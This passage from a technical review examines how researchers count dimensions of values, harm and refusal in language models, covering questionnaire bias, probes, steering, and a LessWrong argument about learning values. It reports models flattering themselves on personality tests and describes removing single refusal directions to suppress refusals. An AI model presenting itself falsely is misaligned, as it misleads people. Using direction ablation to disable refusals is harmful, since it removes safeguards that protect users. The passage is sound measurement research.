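Bias also affects whether the questions in a scale seem to measure the same thing. After scoring, a positive bias raises the forward-keyed answers and lowers the reverse-keyed ones. If bias were the only influence and a proportion p of a long questionnaire were reverse-keyed, the average correlation between questions would be about

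(1 − 2p)²

This is 1 when no questions are reverse-keyed, 0.36 when a fifth are, and 0 when half are.

Meyer and colleagues tested this with the five personality scales and 24 scales and tasks about risk. In the tasks, reverse-keying means changing which label the risky option has. Across these 29 instruments, those with a higher proportion of reverse-keyed questions tended to have a lower average correlation between their questions (r = −.95 for models and −.41 for people). Scales with few or no reverse-keyed questions seemed highly reliable for models, with a Cronbach's alpha (a standard measure of consistency) of .85 to .96, but this consistency disappeared on balanced scales.

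This pattern depended on the choice of questions and persisted when the prompt changed. The correlation stayed between −.83 and −.95 in ten conditions, which varied whether the model saw earlier questions, whether the team took its answers from its text or its probabilities, and which end of the scale came first.

The study covers personality and risk, so its results may not carry over to values. But Schwartz's questionnaires should be among the most vulnerable to the same problem, because they have no reverse-keyed questions. A higher rating always counts in favour of the value that the item describes.

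A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that ten values are unrelated, and that bias accounts for 85% of the variance in models' scores on each. Any two values would then have a correlation of .85, and the first principal component would hold

(1 + 9 × 0.85)/10 = 86.5%

of the variance. At a threshold of 85%, the effective rank would be 1. With a bias share of 12%, which is typical of people, the first component would hold only 21%, and the effective rank would be 9.

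Centring solves most of this problem, because the bias adds the same amount to each of a respondent's ratings. But centring can't recover values from a model that gives every item the same rating, because all its centred scores are zero. It also doesn't correct for a tendency to use only the ends of the scale, which stretches the differences between ratings.

### Flattering answers

Reverse-keyed questions can't detect self-flattering answers. A language model that describes itself in the best light will agree that it is organised and deny that it is messy, just as an organised person would, so the response model attributes these answers to a trait. Self-flattery could still lower the number of dimensions, because it makes answers to questions about different traits correlate.

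*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model answered as 50 personas written to have known scores on the Big Five personality traits, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the second instruction moved all five traits towards the socially approved end in all nine models, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. If models differed mainly in how favourably they presented themselves, the five traits would vary together and look like a single dimension.

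The alternative they tested was forced choice. They paired statements about different traits that were almost equally desirable, and the model had to judge which of the two was more accurate. If desirability adds d to the appeal of both statements, it cancels out of the comparison:

(u₂ + d) − (u₁ + d) = u₂ − u₁

where u₁ and u₂ are how well the statements otherwise fit the persona. A general tendency to agree cancels in the same way.

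In the forced-choice version, only four of the 45 shifts were significant, compared with all 45 in the rating version. The scores also followed the personas' true profiles somewhat less closely, though most correlations were still above .50. Part of both changes could be noise, because the forced-choice version collected 30 answers and the rating version 60. But noise alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop in significant shifts when the scores still tracked the personas reasonably well.

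Forced choice can limit the number of dimensions found. If each comparison awards a fixed number of points, every respondent's scores add up to the same total, so scores on ten values can vary along at most nine dimensions. Okada and colleagues avoided this with a statistical model that estimates each trait from the pattern of choices. They didn't count dimensions or study values, so it remains unknown how many dimensions models would show on a forced-choice version of Schwartz's questionnaire.

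### Questions from real conversations

Questionnaires written for people also look very little like what users normally ask a model. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) builds a test from 104 real queries, including messages to chatbots and letters to an advice column. GPT-4o wrote five answers to each query. Then 681 people rated how similar a selection of the answers were to their own thoughts, and filled in one of Schwartz's questionnaires. An answer counted as a measure of a value only if its ratings had a correlation of at least .30 with how strongly the raters held that value.

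Few texts written or labelled to express a particular value passed this kind of check. When the team asked GPT-4o to write answers expressing specific values, only 11% of the answers matched the intended value. In samples from two earlier datasets, where annotators or models had judged which values a text expressed, 5% and 10% of the labels matched. So a text can sound like it expresses a value without appealing to the people who hold it. This concern also applies to studies of activations. Abootorabi and colleagues calculated their value directions from arguments that crowdworkers had labelled by reading them, so the directions may partly represent how text expressing each value sounds.

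Han and colleagues had 44 models rate the answers the same way people did, and centred each model's scores. Most models scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction, and low on tradition, power and achievement. Larger models' scores differed more between values, while smaller models had similar scores on all ten.

The ten scales' high alphas, from .76 for tradition to .96 for power, are weak evidence that models have ten distinct values. Han's team kept only answers that correlated positively with a value, so all of the items are forward-keyed, and Meyer's team found similar alphas on forward-keyed scales where bias accounted for most of the consistency. Han's team averaged over prompts with the options in both orders, which cancels a preference for the first or last option but not a tendency to agree.

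In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) took the same answers and, without asking for ratings of them, calculated how likely each of eight open models was to write each one. They then compared the results with the models' ratings on Schwartz's 40-question questionnaire. This is a useful test of elicitation because they looked for value structure inside one model at a time.

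On the questionnaire, the value a question measured explained an average of 53% of the variation in a model's ratings, compared with 23% for shuffled labels. For the probabilities, the value labels explained only about 4%, no more than shuffled labels would. The labels explained 8.4% of the variation in people's ratings of the same answers, compared with 2.3% by chance, so the low figure for the probabilities wasn't due to a lack of value structure in the answers.

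One explanation is that questionnaires make it obvious what they measure. The models could usually tell which value a questionnaire item was about, but could hardly do so for the real-world answers. When the team reworded the questionnaire to make the values less obvious, the share of variation the values explained fell from 53% to 43%. It fell in only five of the eight models, and the overall change wasn't quite significant (p = .078). Rewording a personality questionnaire in the same way had a clearer effect, lowering the share from 49% to 24%, with a drop in all eight models.

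Comparing four base models with their instruction-tuned versions gave a similar result. Tuning raised the share from 42% to 61% with the original wording, but left it at about 45% with the new wording. By contrast, Abootorabi's team found that tuning made the arrangement of values in Qwen3.5-9B's activations less like the human circle. So instruction tuning can seem to make a model's values clearer or less clear, depending on whether researchers ask the model about them or examine its activations.

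Song and colleagues used the total log-probability of each answer, which falls as an answer gets longer and also depends on how unusual its wording is. Differences in length and wording could therefore hide a modest effect of values. After a correction for length, the two methods still ranked values clearly differently, but the correction couldn't remove the effect of wording. The lack of structure in the probabilities is good evidence that questionnaires exaggerate how cleanly models separate values, but weaker evidence that models don't separate them at all.

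### Values with and without an instruction

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* shows how elicitation affects the directions inside a model. It used 26,334 messages that people had sent to chatbots. For each of Schwartz's ten values, a model answered the messages once with no special instruction and once with an instruction to prioritise that value. Another model sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. Differences in mean activations then gave an unprompted direction and a prompted direction for each value.

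The two directions for a value partly overlap. The team split each pair into a shared axis and a difference axis at a right angle to it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first two principal components of the ten shared axes explained 72.5% of the variance.

Ten directions of equal length, all at right angles to one another, give a baseline for this figure. Centring them leaves nine dimensions with equal variance, so any two hold 2/9 of the variance, or 22%. Random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would give about the same result, because they are nearly always close to right angles. A component shared by all ten directions wouldn't raise the figure, because centring removes it. If the values formed a perfect circle, two components would hold 100% of the variance.

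The ten shared axes come much closer to lying in a plane than chance would predict, as they should if they resemble the human circle. Their arrangement within the plane fits the theory less well. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, the four higher-order groups scored .71, compared with .56 for random directions, and the ten separate values scored .29, compared with .23 for random directions. In the other two models tested, the ten values scored barely higher than random directions.

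The difference axes didn't form a circle, and their first two components held less of the variance. When the team subtracted each unprompted direction from the corresponding prompted one, the ten results pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of .48. If they were equally long and equally similar, a single axis would hold

(1 + 9 × 0.48)/10 = 53%

of their variance, which is within the 48–68% that the paper reports. Asking for a value therefore adds a large component that has little to do with which value it is.

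The team thinks this component reflects a general tendency to follow instructions. Steering along it made two models slightly better at following instructions about grammatical gender in translations, but didn't consistently help with format and length instructions. Anyone who used only prompted directions, without centring them, could mistake this component for a general value dimension.

Unprompted directions also depend more than prompted ones on the part that the two share. Steering Qwen2.5-7B along the unprompted directions, which represent values the model expresses without being told to, raised its ratings of the target values by an average of 1.86 points on a six-point scale. Without the shared part, the increase was only 0.23 points. The prompted directions raised the ratings by 2.44 points, and by 1.31 without the shared part.

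### Which low counts this explains

Elicitation is a good explanation for a dominant first component in questionnaire answers, especially if all the questions are forward-keyed and nobody has centred the ratings. Response bias may have contributed to the component that Plisiecki and colleagues found across 45 questionnaires, although its link with claims of inner experience suggests the content of the questions mattered too. Elicitation may also help explain the large first component that Domingues and colleagues found in misbehaviour. Their eight scores all run from good to bad, so anything that made a fine-tuned model's answers look generally worse would have raised them all.

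The number of dimensions found for refusal also depends on how it is elicited. Comparing harmful requests with harmless ones gives one direction, while Joad and colleagues found 11 distinct directions by comparing several kinds of refusal. Their steering results also look different when refusals of harmful and harmless requests are treated like answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed questions. Strong steering made Gemma refuse nearly everything, as a response bias would. At moderate strength, two of the directions had the same effect on harmful requests but very different effects on harmless ones. If both had acted through a single internal quantity, their effects on harmless requests should have matched too, so at least two quantities must have changed.

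The finding that one direction can control refusal of harmful requests still holds when behaviour is elicited differently. Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in all 13 of their models, which wrote their answers freely instead of choosing from a scale. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reports that the refusal direction was less active when models had to answer with a letter, but this only affects when the model uses the direction, which can still control refusal.

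The links between different kinds of misbehaviour are also not an artefact of rating scales or of a single set of training examples. Wang and colleagues linked the toxic persona feature to misalignment across several kinds of training data, and they measured misalignment from open-ended answers.

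## Whether the count comes from the probing method

The difference in means between two sets of texts is always a single direction, however many ways the texts differ. A low count could therefore reflect the calculation more than the model, even with better prompts, and so could some high counts.

### What each method can return

| Method | Largest count it can return |
|---|---|
| One difference in means | 1 |
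| One linear probe for two classes | 1 |
| Principal components of k directions | k, or k − 1 after centring |
| New probes, each trained after removing the earlier directions | As many as the differences between the texts allow, relevant or not |
| Sparse autoencoder | The number of entries in its dictionary |

A count at the top of its range can be as uninformative as a count of one. Reblitz-Richardson measured the directions for six moral foundations at 37 points during the training of a small OLMo model. Before training, the probes' accuracy was near chance (51%), and their directions already had the maximum of five effective dimensions. After 5,000 training steps, the probes were 97% accurate and the count was still five. The average similarity between the directions, however, rose from 0.06 to 0.34 and then fell to 0.29. Similarity is the better measure here because the dimension count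 is the same for the random network and the trained one.

### Fifty-five directions and one shared baseline

Suppose a researcher collects harmful texts in 55 categories and compares each category with the same set of harmless texts. Each difference in means contains whatever separates harmful texts in general from that harmless set, plus whatever is peculiar to the category. Let the general part be three times as long as the specific part:

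vᵢ = 3c + sᵢ

The common component c and the specific parts sᵢ all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Each direction has a squared length of 9 + 1 = 10, and any two directions have a dot product of 9, so their cosine similarity is 9/10 = 0.9.

The table of these products has 10 on the diagonal and 9 everywhere else. A 55 × 55 table of nines has one nonzero eigenvalue, 55 × 9 = 495, and the extra 1 on the diagonal adds 1 to all 55 eigenvalues. The first component therefore accounts for 496 of the total 550, or about 90%, and the other 54 account for 1 each. Centring removes the first component and leaves the 54 equal ones.

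| Measure | Without centring | With centring |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank at 90% | 1 | 49 |
| Effective rank at 95% | 28 | 52 |
| Participation ratio | 1.2 | 54 |

All six numbers describe the same 55 directions, and adding categories wouldn't settle which number is best. With k categories, the first component holds 0.9 + 0.1/k of the variance without centring, which is always more than 90%. At a 90% threshold, a thousand kinds of harm would therefore still have an effective rank of 1, even if each had a part specific to it.

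The calculation is the same whether c is the model's general representation of harmfulness or an incidental feature of the harmless set, such as shorter sentences. The harm probes that Shah and colleagues trained with ten shared harmless prompts overlap even more than this, since their effective rank was 1 at a 95% threshold. For a set built the same way to have that rank, the common component would have to be at least 4.3 times as long as each specific part.

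A shared baseline may not account for all of that similarity. Reblitz-Richardson's six unrelated concepts also shared a baseline, and their similarity was only 0.53, about what we would expect if the common and specific parts of each vector were equally long. But that baseline had 40 texts, and a baseline of ten texts is less reliable.

Sampling error in the baseline also enters every direction. Suppose the 55 categories were just random groups of n harmless texts, and the baseline was another m texts of the same kind. Each difference in means would be pure noise, with a variance proportional to 1/n + 1/m. Any two would share the baseline's part, 1/m, so their similarity would be about

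(1/m) / (1/n + 1/m) = n / (n + m)

With ten texts in every group, this is 0.5, even though the categories don't differ. With 990 texts in the baseline, it would be 0.01. Trained probes may not follow this formula exactly, but they also learn from shared texts.

### Why directions with a similarity of 0.5 can steer alike

If each direction is the sum of a common part c and an equally long specific part sᵢ, any two directions have a similarity of 0.5, and each has a similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with c. In a set of 11 such directions, the first component holds 55% of the variance, but the effective rank at 95% is 10 out of a possible 11.

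Steering would suggest only one dimension. A push of length a along any of the 11 directions moves the activation 0.71a along c. If only c affects whether the model refuses, pushes of equal length along the 11 directions raise refusals equally, and each needs to be only 1.4 times as long as a push along c to have the same effect.

This could explain why the 11 refusal directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* steered so similarly, with the part specific to each direction affecting little but the wording. But the example also implies that removing any one direction takes away half of the common signal (0.71²), so all 11 removals should have the same effect. In Qwen 7B, removing a single direction stopped from about 1% to 74% of refusals, depending on the direction. The real directions must differ in how much of the common component they contain, or the model must use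 something besides that component.

### Small samples in large spaces

An average over 32 texts is a noisy estimate of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If noise makes up a share q of a direction's squared length, two independent estimates of that direction will have a similarity of about 1 − q. Independent noise can therefore make one dimension count as many. For example, 55 estimates of a single direction, each half noise, would have a similarity of about 0.5 to one another and an effective rank of 50 at the 95% threshold. Noise from a shared baseline has the opposite effect and lowers the count.

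Joad's categories needed this kind of check because, if two of them used the same 32 benign prompts, noise alone could have given their directions a similarity of 0.5, about what the team found. The directions held up on fresh prompts. Joad and colleagues drew 100 separate samples from a pool of nearly 20,000 prompts, each with 32 refused harmful prompts and 32 accepted benign ones. The directions from these samples had an average similarity of 0.96 to the direction for the whole pool, whereas pure noise would have given a figure near zero. Using up to 128 prompts per category instead of 32 changed the refusal rates under steering by at most four percentage points.

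The evidence is weaker for the smallest categories. The team had only 47 suitable hate speech prompts, so any two samples of 32 shared at least 17. This overlap would have made the estimates look more stable than they were.

Reblitz-Richardson trained each probe on 64 texts, and each probe had 2,049 adjustable numbers. With so few texts, many directions can separate them perfectly, and accuracy can't be used to choose among those directions. Reblitz-Richardson therefore retrained each probe on 200 random resamples of the texts. In the later layers, the new directions nearly always had an average similarity above 0.8 to the original, while in the early layers it was mostly between 0.74 and 0.80. These figures somewhat overstate the similarity, because a resample reuses about 63% of the original pairs.

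The choice of estimator made a larger difference. On the same texts, a foundation's probe and its difference in means had an average similarity of only 0.67 to 0.72. In the first layer, the average similarity between the six foundations was 0.22 with probes and 0.41 with differences in means. A third method, which takes the first principal component of the differences between paired texts, gave directions whose similarity to the probes was 0.07 to 0.26.

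Shah's team had only 20 prompts for each harm probe and held out a tenth of the data for testing. The test data was either two whole prompts or scattered words from prompts also used in training.

### What a probe has learned

A probe can also score well by learning the wrong thing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem in ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task that gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn the control task only by memorising each word's label.

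A linear probe scored 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on the control task. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because it did nearly as well on the control, its tagging score was weak evidence that ELMo represented parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two scores selectivity. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity, so the choice of measure could reverse a comparison.

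*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) still uses this method, subtracting a control score from its measure of how far training engages with a concept. Barez and colleagues explain that when selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether a probe relied on spurious features.

High selectivity doesn't rule out spurious features either. A control with random labels detects memorising, but a probe that has learned the topic of a text will still score higher on the real labels. To detect that, the control has to preserve the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for probes that predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting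 position. The paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes did better with the real labels. A similar test for value probes would shuffle the labels among texts on the same topic.

Probes for harm seem to rely heavily on wording. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to separate malicious from harmless requests. The probes were nearly always over 98% accurate on new requests from the same collections. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases in the requests usually scored above 95%.

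The team then had GPT-4o replace only the harmful part of each request, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classed 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as malicious. They also misclassified 40% to 80% of innocent questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Shah and colleagues report similar mistakes by their own probes, one of which gave "weapons" a harm score of 0.92 in a sentence about a chef's knives.

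When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions more freely, the probes classed 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The team takes this as further evidence that the probes had learned phrasing, but it is less convincing than the first test because the probes also classed most harmful requests from an unfamiliar collection as harmless. They may class any wording they haven't seen as harmless.

The models may still have a concept of harm, since a probe will use an easier cue if one is available, but the cues that probes use affect the count. If all 55 probes learn how people phrase dangerous requests, they will nearly coincide and harm will look one-dimensional, whereas if each learns the vocabulary of its own subject, they will diverge and harm will seem to have dozens of dimensions. Shah and colleagues sorted their probes into clusters and compared these with broader categories of harm. The clusters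 matched the categories no better than chance, so the small differences between the probes didn't correspond to the kind of harm.

### Features that are not single lines

Probes and differences in means can find only straight lines. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need at least two dimensions. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be reducible because they could vary independently, and dog breeds might be reducible because a dog is usually described as one breed.

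The days of the week come close to qualifying. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent them in a circle, in calendar order. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that these models use the circle to calculate, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

A circle like this can give different counts depending on the method. The difference in means between all seven days and other words points to the centre of the circle, so it has one dimension and doesn't show the order of the days. The seven directions from the centre to each day lie in a plane, so they have two principal components. A sparse autoencoder tends to cover the circle with many separate entries, so Engels's team had to group similar entries to find the circle.

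*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) questions whether the circle is continuous. When Gupta and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B around the circle in equal steps, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Engels's team had reported that times of day shift a day's position towards its neighbours, but Gupta and colleagues found that clock times moved it by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Steering along the circle barely affected the hour the model predicted, while steering in another direction changed it by one to two hours.

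The paper concludes that the model has seven separate states for the days of the week, which happen to lie in a ring. Steering closer to the output gave smoother changes, so this finding depends partly on where researchers intervene. Days may also be a special case, because there is no day between Monday and Tuesday. But the result is a warning for studies of Schwartz's circle, where neighbouring values are supposed to blend into each other. Finding twenty value directions in the right order wouldn't show that a model represents anything between tradition and conformity. Testing that would require texts that express something in between.

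A linear search can miss other kinds of feature. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for neurons that track the size of a number in 17 models. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with the number, they found only neurons whose activity rose or fell steadily as the number grew. When they used a criterion that allowed for curves, they also found, in every model, neurons that responded most to numbers in the middle of the range. A linear value probe could just as easily miss a feature that was most active for, say, moderate ambition.

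### What can be read out and what the model uses

The direction that best detects a property may not be the one that best changes behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this with a family of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference in means, Σ describes how texts vary within each class, I is the identity matrix and λ is a number the researcher chooses. When λ is very large, w is the difference in means. When λ is small, w gives less weight to anything that varies a lot among texts of the same class, which usually makes it a better detector.

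The study compared steering directions in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. The best detector was not the best direction for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. For truthfulness, the best detector changed the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference in means did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, but a direction between them steered better than either. Most of that advantage disappeared when detection and steering used matching texts.

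The same adjustment can transform a dimension count. Take the 55 directions 3c + sᵢ again, and suppose that the variance within each class is 9 along c and 1 along every specific part. With λ at zero, the formula divides each part by its variance:

(3/9)c + sᵢ

The similarity between any two directions falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when the method looks for the directions that best tell the texts apart, rather than for how their averages differ. The same change raises the effective rank at 90%, without centring, from 1 to 49. Researchers have to intervene on the model to find out what its later layers use.

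This may be why Reblitz-Richardson's moral directions were more alike when computed as differences in means than when found with probes. According to the paper, the difference in means keeps more of what the foundations share.

### What the method cannot explain

A defender of the low counts can reply that the probing method alone doesn't explain why steering along a direction makes a model refuse. Subtracting averages always yields a direction, but most directions have little effect on any particular behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker found that steering towards "unknown" raised models' refusal rate by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions they had been getting wrong with little consistency. A random direction with the same side effects raised it by only 1 to 9 points.

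Wu and colleagues set a stricter test. A concept passed if its direction made the concept more likely, a contrasting direction reversed the effect, and random directions did neither. In each of five Qwen3 models, between 71% and 100% of the 24 concepts passed.

Results also carry over from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker translated directions between their three models with a map fitted to neutral text. The translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance performance, and the translated differences in means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. Models from different developers must have something in common for this to work.

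These are good reasons to believe that the directions matter, but they don't establish how many there are. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.016 to any given direction. Each of the 11 directions in the earlier example has a similarity of 0.71 to the common component, so all of them would easily outperform a random direction even if refusal had only one control. A limit built into a method also carries over perfectly from model to model, as Reblitz-Richardson's count of five did.

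The probing method doesn't explain all the similarity between directions either. Even with matched neutral texts, the moral directions were more alike than directions for unrelated concepts. Arditi and colleagues also controlled whether each model refused harmful requests using a single direction, which would probably not have worked if refusal needed several independent signals.

### Checks for a dimension count

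A count of dimensions is more trustworthy if it passes these checks:

1. The method could have given a different answer. Researchers can state the largest and smallest possible counts and repeat the analysis on an untrained model.
2. The method finds the right number in artificial data with a known structure. Engels and colleagues tested their search this way. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges not having done so for the test of whether moral foundations form two groups.
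3. Each category has its own matched comparison texts, or the shared baseline is much larger than any category.
4. The researchers report the count with and without centring, and at several thresholds.
5. The directions stay much the same on fresh texts and with a second estimator.
6. The probes still work when topic and wording don't give the answer away.
7. The researchers choose features and settings on one set of data and report results on another. In one model that Wu and colleagues tested, the apparent selectivity of single neurons for concepts fell from about 6 to about 2 on new data.
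8. The researchers look for curved features and separate states as well as straight lines.
9. Interventions are equally strong in every model. Wu and colleagues found that steering seemed to work better in larger models when they measured its strength in raw units, but the trend disappeared when they corrected for this.
10. The directions affect behaviour more than random ones do, on a measure with more than two outcomes.
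11. The count is similar in models from other developers.

The effective rank of 1 for the 55 harm probes fails the third check and probably the sixth. Joad's 11 refusal directions do well on the fifth check, at least on fresh prompts, but ten of them fail the third. Reblitz-Richardson used matched texts, resampling and more than one estimator, but the count of five fails the first check.

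## Whether a single direction means that the value behind it is simple

Even if a count of one direction passes every check, the value behind it could be simple or complicated. The spam filter's single total, for example, depended on 10,000 weights. The difference matters to anyone who wants to teach a machine human values, because a simple value should take fewer examples to learn.

### Fewer dimensions, fewer examples

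*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that human values are learnable only because they have few dimensions. Its author suggests that evolution compressed human motivation into a small number of channels, so that small genetic changes could alter behaviour. Inferring people's values from their actions would then require estimating only a few unknown quantities. The author sees the inconsistency of human values as a good sign, because lossy compression would produce it.

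The post backs this up with a formula from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They studied how a machine can learn a task by watching an expert when nobody tells it what the expert wants. They assume that each situation s has k known features, with values from 0 to 1. In driving, one feature might be whether the car has just hit another. The expert's reward is a weighted sum of the features:

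R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The learner knows the features φ but not the weights w, whose absolute values add up to at most 1. It watches m demonstrations, estimates how much of each feature the expert accumulates, and looks for a way of behaving that accumulates about the same amounts. Abbeel and Ng prove that this many demonstrations are enough:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Here ε is the largest acceptable shortfall in total reward compared with the expert, and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. With a discount factor of γ, a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, so the learner looks about 10 steps ahead when γ is 0.9 and about 100 when it is 0.99.

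The post uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With 10 features and γ = 0.9, the first part of the formula is 20/0.0001 = 200,000 and the logarithm is 5.99. Multiplying them gives about 1.2 million demonstrations.

| Discount factor | 10 features | 1,000 features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 1.2 million | 212 million | 177 |
| γ = 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion | 177 |

The post rounds the ratio to "about 200" and the largest number to 20 billion. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't support the conclusion that complex values would take at least 20 billion examples to learn.

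One reason is that Abbeel and Ng proved that this number is sufficient, not that it is necessary. In one of their experiments, an expert moved around a grid with 64 features and γ = 0.99. The formula gives about a billion demonstrations here at the post's settings, but the algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few.

The post also describes ε = 0.1 as a tolerance of 10%, but it is 0.1% of the maximum when γ is 0.99, because ε is an amount of total reward, which can be as high as 1/(1 − γ), or 100. Allowing a shortfall of 10% of the maximum would reduce the 21 billion to about 2.1 million, though the ratio would still be 177.

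The ratio itself depends on a step in the proof that later work improved. Abbeel and Ng keep the combined error across all k features small by estimating each feature √k times more precisely, which takes k times as many demonstrations. But because the weights add up to at most 1, the error in the total reward can't be larger than the largest error in any one feature, so the extra precision isn't needed. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, give a bound for a similar algorithm without the factor of k:

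m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

where ε′ is at most a third of ε. Going from 10 features to 1,000 now multiplies the number of demonstrations by only 1.77. Syed and Schapire believe the same analysis applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Their version assumes that the learner knows whether each feature is good or bad, but doubling the number of features removes that assumption and barely changes the logarithm.

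The post's author is "confident in the direction, not confident in the numbers". Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment gives the direction some support, because the algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when they told it in advance which features affected the reward. But these bounds give little reason to think that 1,000 dimensions would make values impossible to learn.

A bigger limitation is that the algorithm is given the features in advance. In a driving simulation with 15 features, two minutes of driving were enough for it to imitate a driver's style, including that of a driver who hit as many cars as possible. The simulator identified collisions, so the algorithm didn't have to learn what one was. Nobody has a program that measures cruelty or fairness like this, and writing one could be most of the work.

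### A direction for goodness and a direction for elephants

One reader of *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* cited emergent misalignment as further evidence, since a few directions seem to control it. Another replied that such a direction represents the model's rating of how good something is, and that producing the rating can still take a great deal of information. A model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant", but a single number wouldn't be enough to explain elephants to an alien.

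This objection is about description length, the amount of information needed to specify a value. That amount depends on what the recipient already has. In Llama 3.1 8B, a direction is 4,096 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits each. This is enough to specify goodness to someone who has the model. Someone without the model would also need whichever of its 8 billion weights turn a description of an action into a position along that direction. At 8 bits each, all the weights take up 8 gigabytes, about a million times as much as the direction.

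The first reader accepted most of this, agreeing that the direction is a scale and that the model's knowledge of goodness is in the weights that connect the scale to everything else. But those weights also hold what the model knows about grammar, geography and programming, so its knowledge of goodness must take up much less than 8 gigabytes. The reader then proposed an imaginary test, a principal component analysis of people's ratings of how good many possible actions are. The reader guessed that fewer than ten components would explain most of the variation, with general goodness as the first.

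That guess could be correct without making values simple. Suppose that 1,000 people each rate 10,000 actions, and that a single component explains every rating. Person i's rating of action j is then

aᵢ × gⱼ

where a is how strongly the person responds and g is how good the action is. This replaces 10 million ratings with 11,000 numbers, a large saving, but 10,000 of those numbers are the list of how good each action is. The number of components is the number of such lists. It doesn't show whether a short rule could produce a list, or how to rate an action that isn't on it.

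Another objection to the bottleneck argument is that even if the brain's built-in reward system is simple, a person's values could be much more complicated, because they also depend on a lifetime of experience. The same is true of an AI trained with a simple objective on complicated data. The post's author accepts that the description length of each dimension can be high, "but not arbitrarily high", and says the argument applies to evolved creatures. An AI might have no such bottleneck, which could make its values harder to infer than a person's.

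### Components of human preferences

The post cites *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that a few dimensions capture most of the variation in preferences. The researchers used 550,000 comparisons, each between a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. People chose the preferred answer in some comparisons, and GPT models chose it in others. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the rejected answer's activation from the preferred answer's, then found the principal components of these differences.

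The analysis gave one component for each dimension of the model's activations, which meant 2,048 for a model based on Gemma 2B and 4,096 for one based on Llama 3 8B. The team worked mainly with the first 100. Most of the components that did well on a particular quality, such as humour or scientific rigour, were among the first 40.

The team tested whether several components are better than one by using a few examples of each kind of preference to weight the 100 components. The table compares the accuracy of the weighted components with that of a single trained direction and of 100 random directions weighted in the same way. It shows the better of two kinds of random direction.

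| Model and test | One trained direction | 100 random directions | 100 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, five qualities such as humour | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Gemma 2B, chat, safety and reasoning | 73.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, five qualities such as humour | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, chat, safety and reasoning | 87.1% | 86.8% | 88.5% |

The gains are evidence against a single dimension, because one fixed direction can't favour jokes in one case and rigour in another. But in Gemma 2B, random directions achieved about 70% of the gain in both tests, so much of the benefit came from adapting to the examples, whichever directions were used. Accuracy kept rising until the method had about 100 components, many more than the ten the reader expected.

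These components also say less about preferences than the paper's title suggests. If z is the difference between the two answers' activations, the components depend only on the average of

z zᵀ

provided that the differences average to zero, as the paper assumes. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers changes z to −z, which leaves z zᵀ the same. The components would therefore be identical if every person had made the opposite choice. They describe how pairs of answers differ, and people's choices matter only later, when the method weights the components. So the study can't show how many dimensions human preferences have.

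### Whether people need directions of their own

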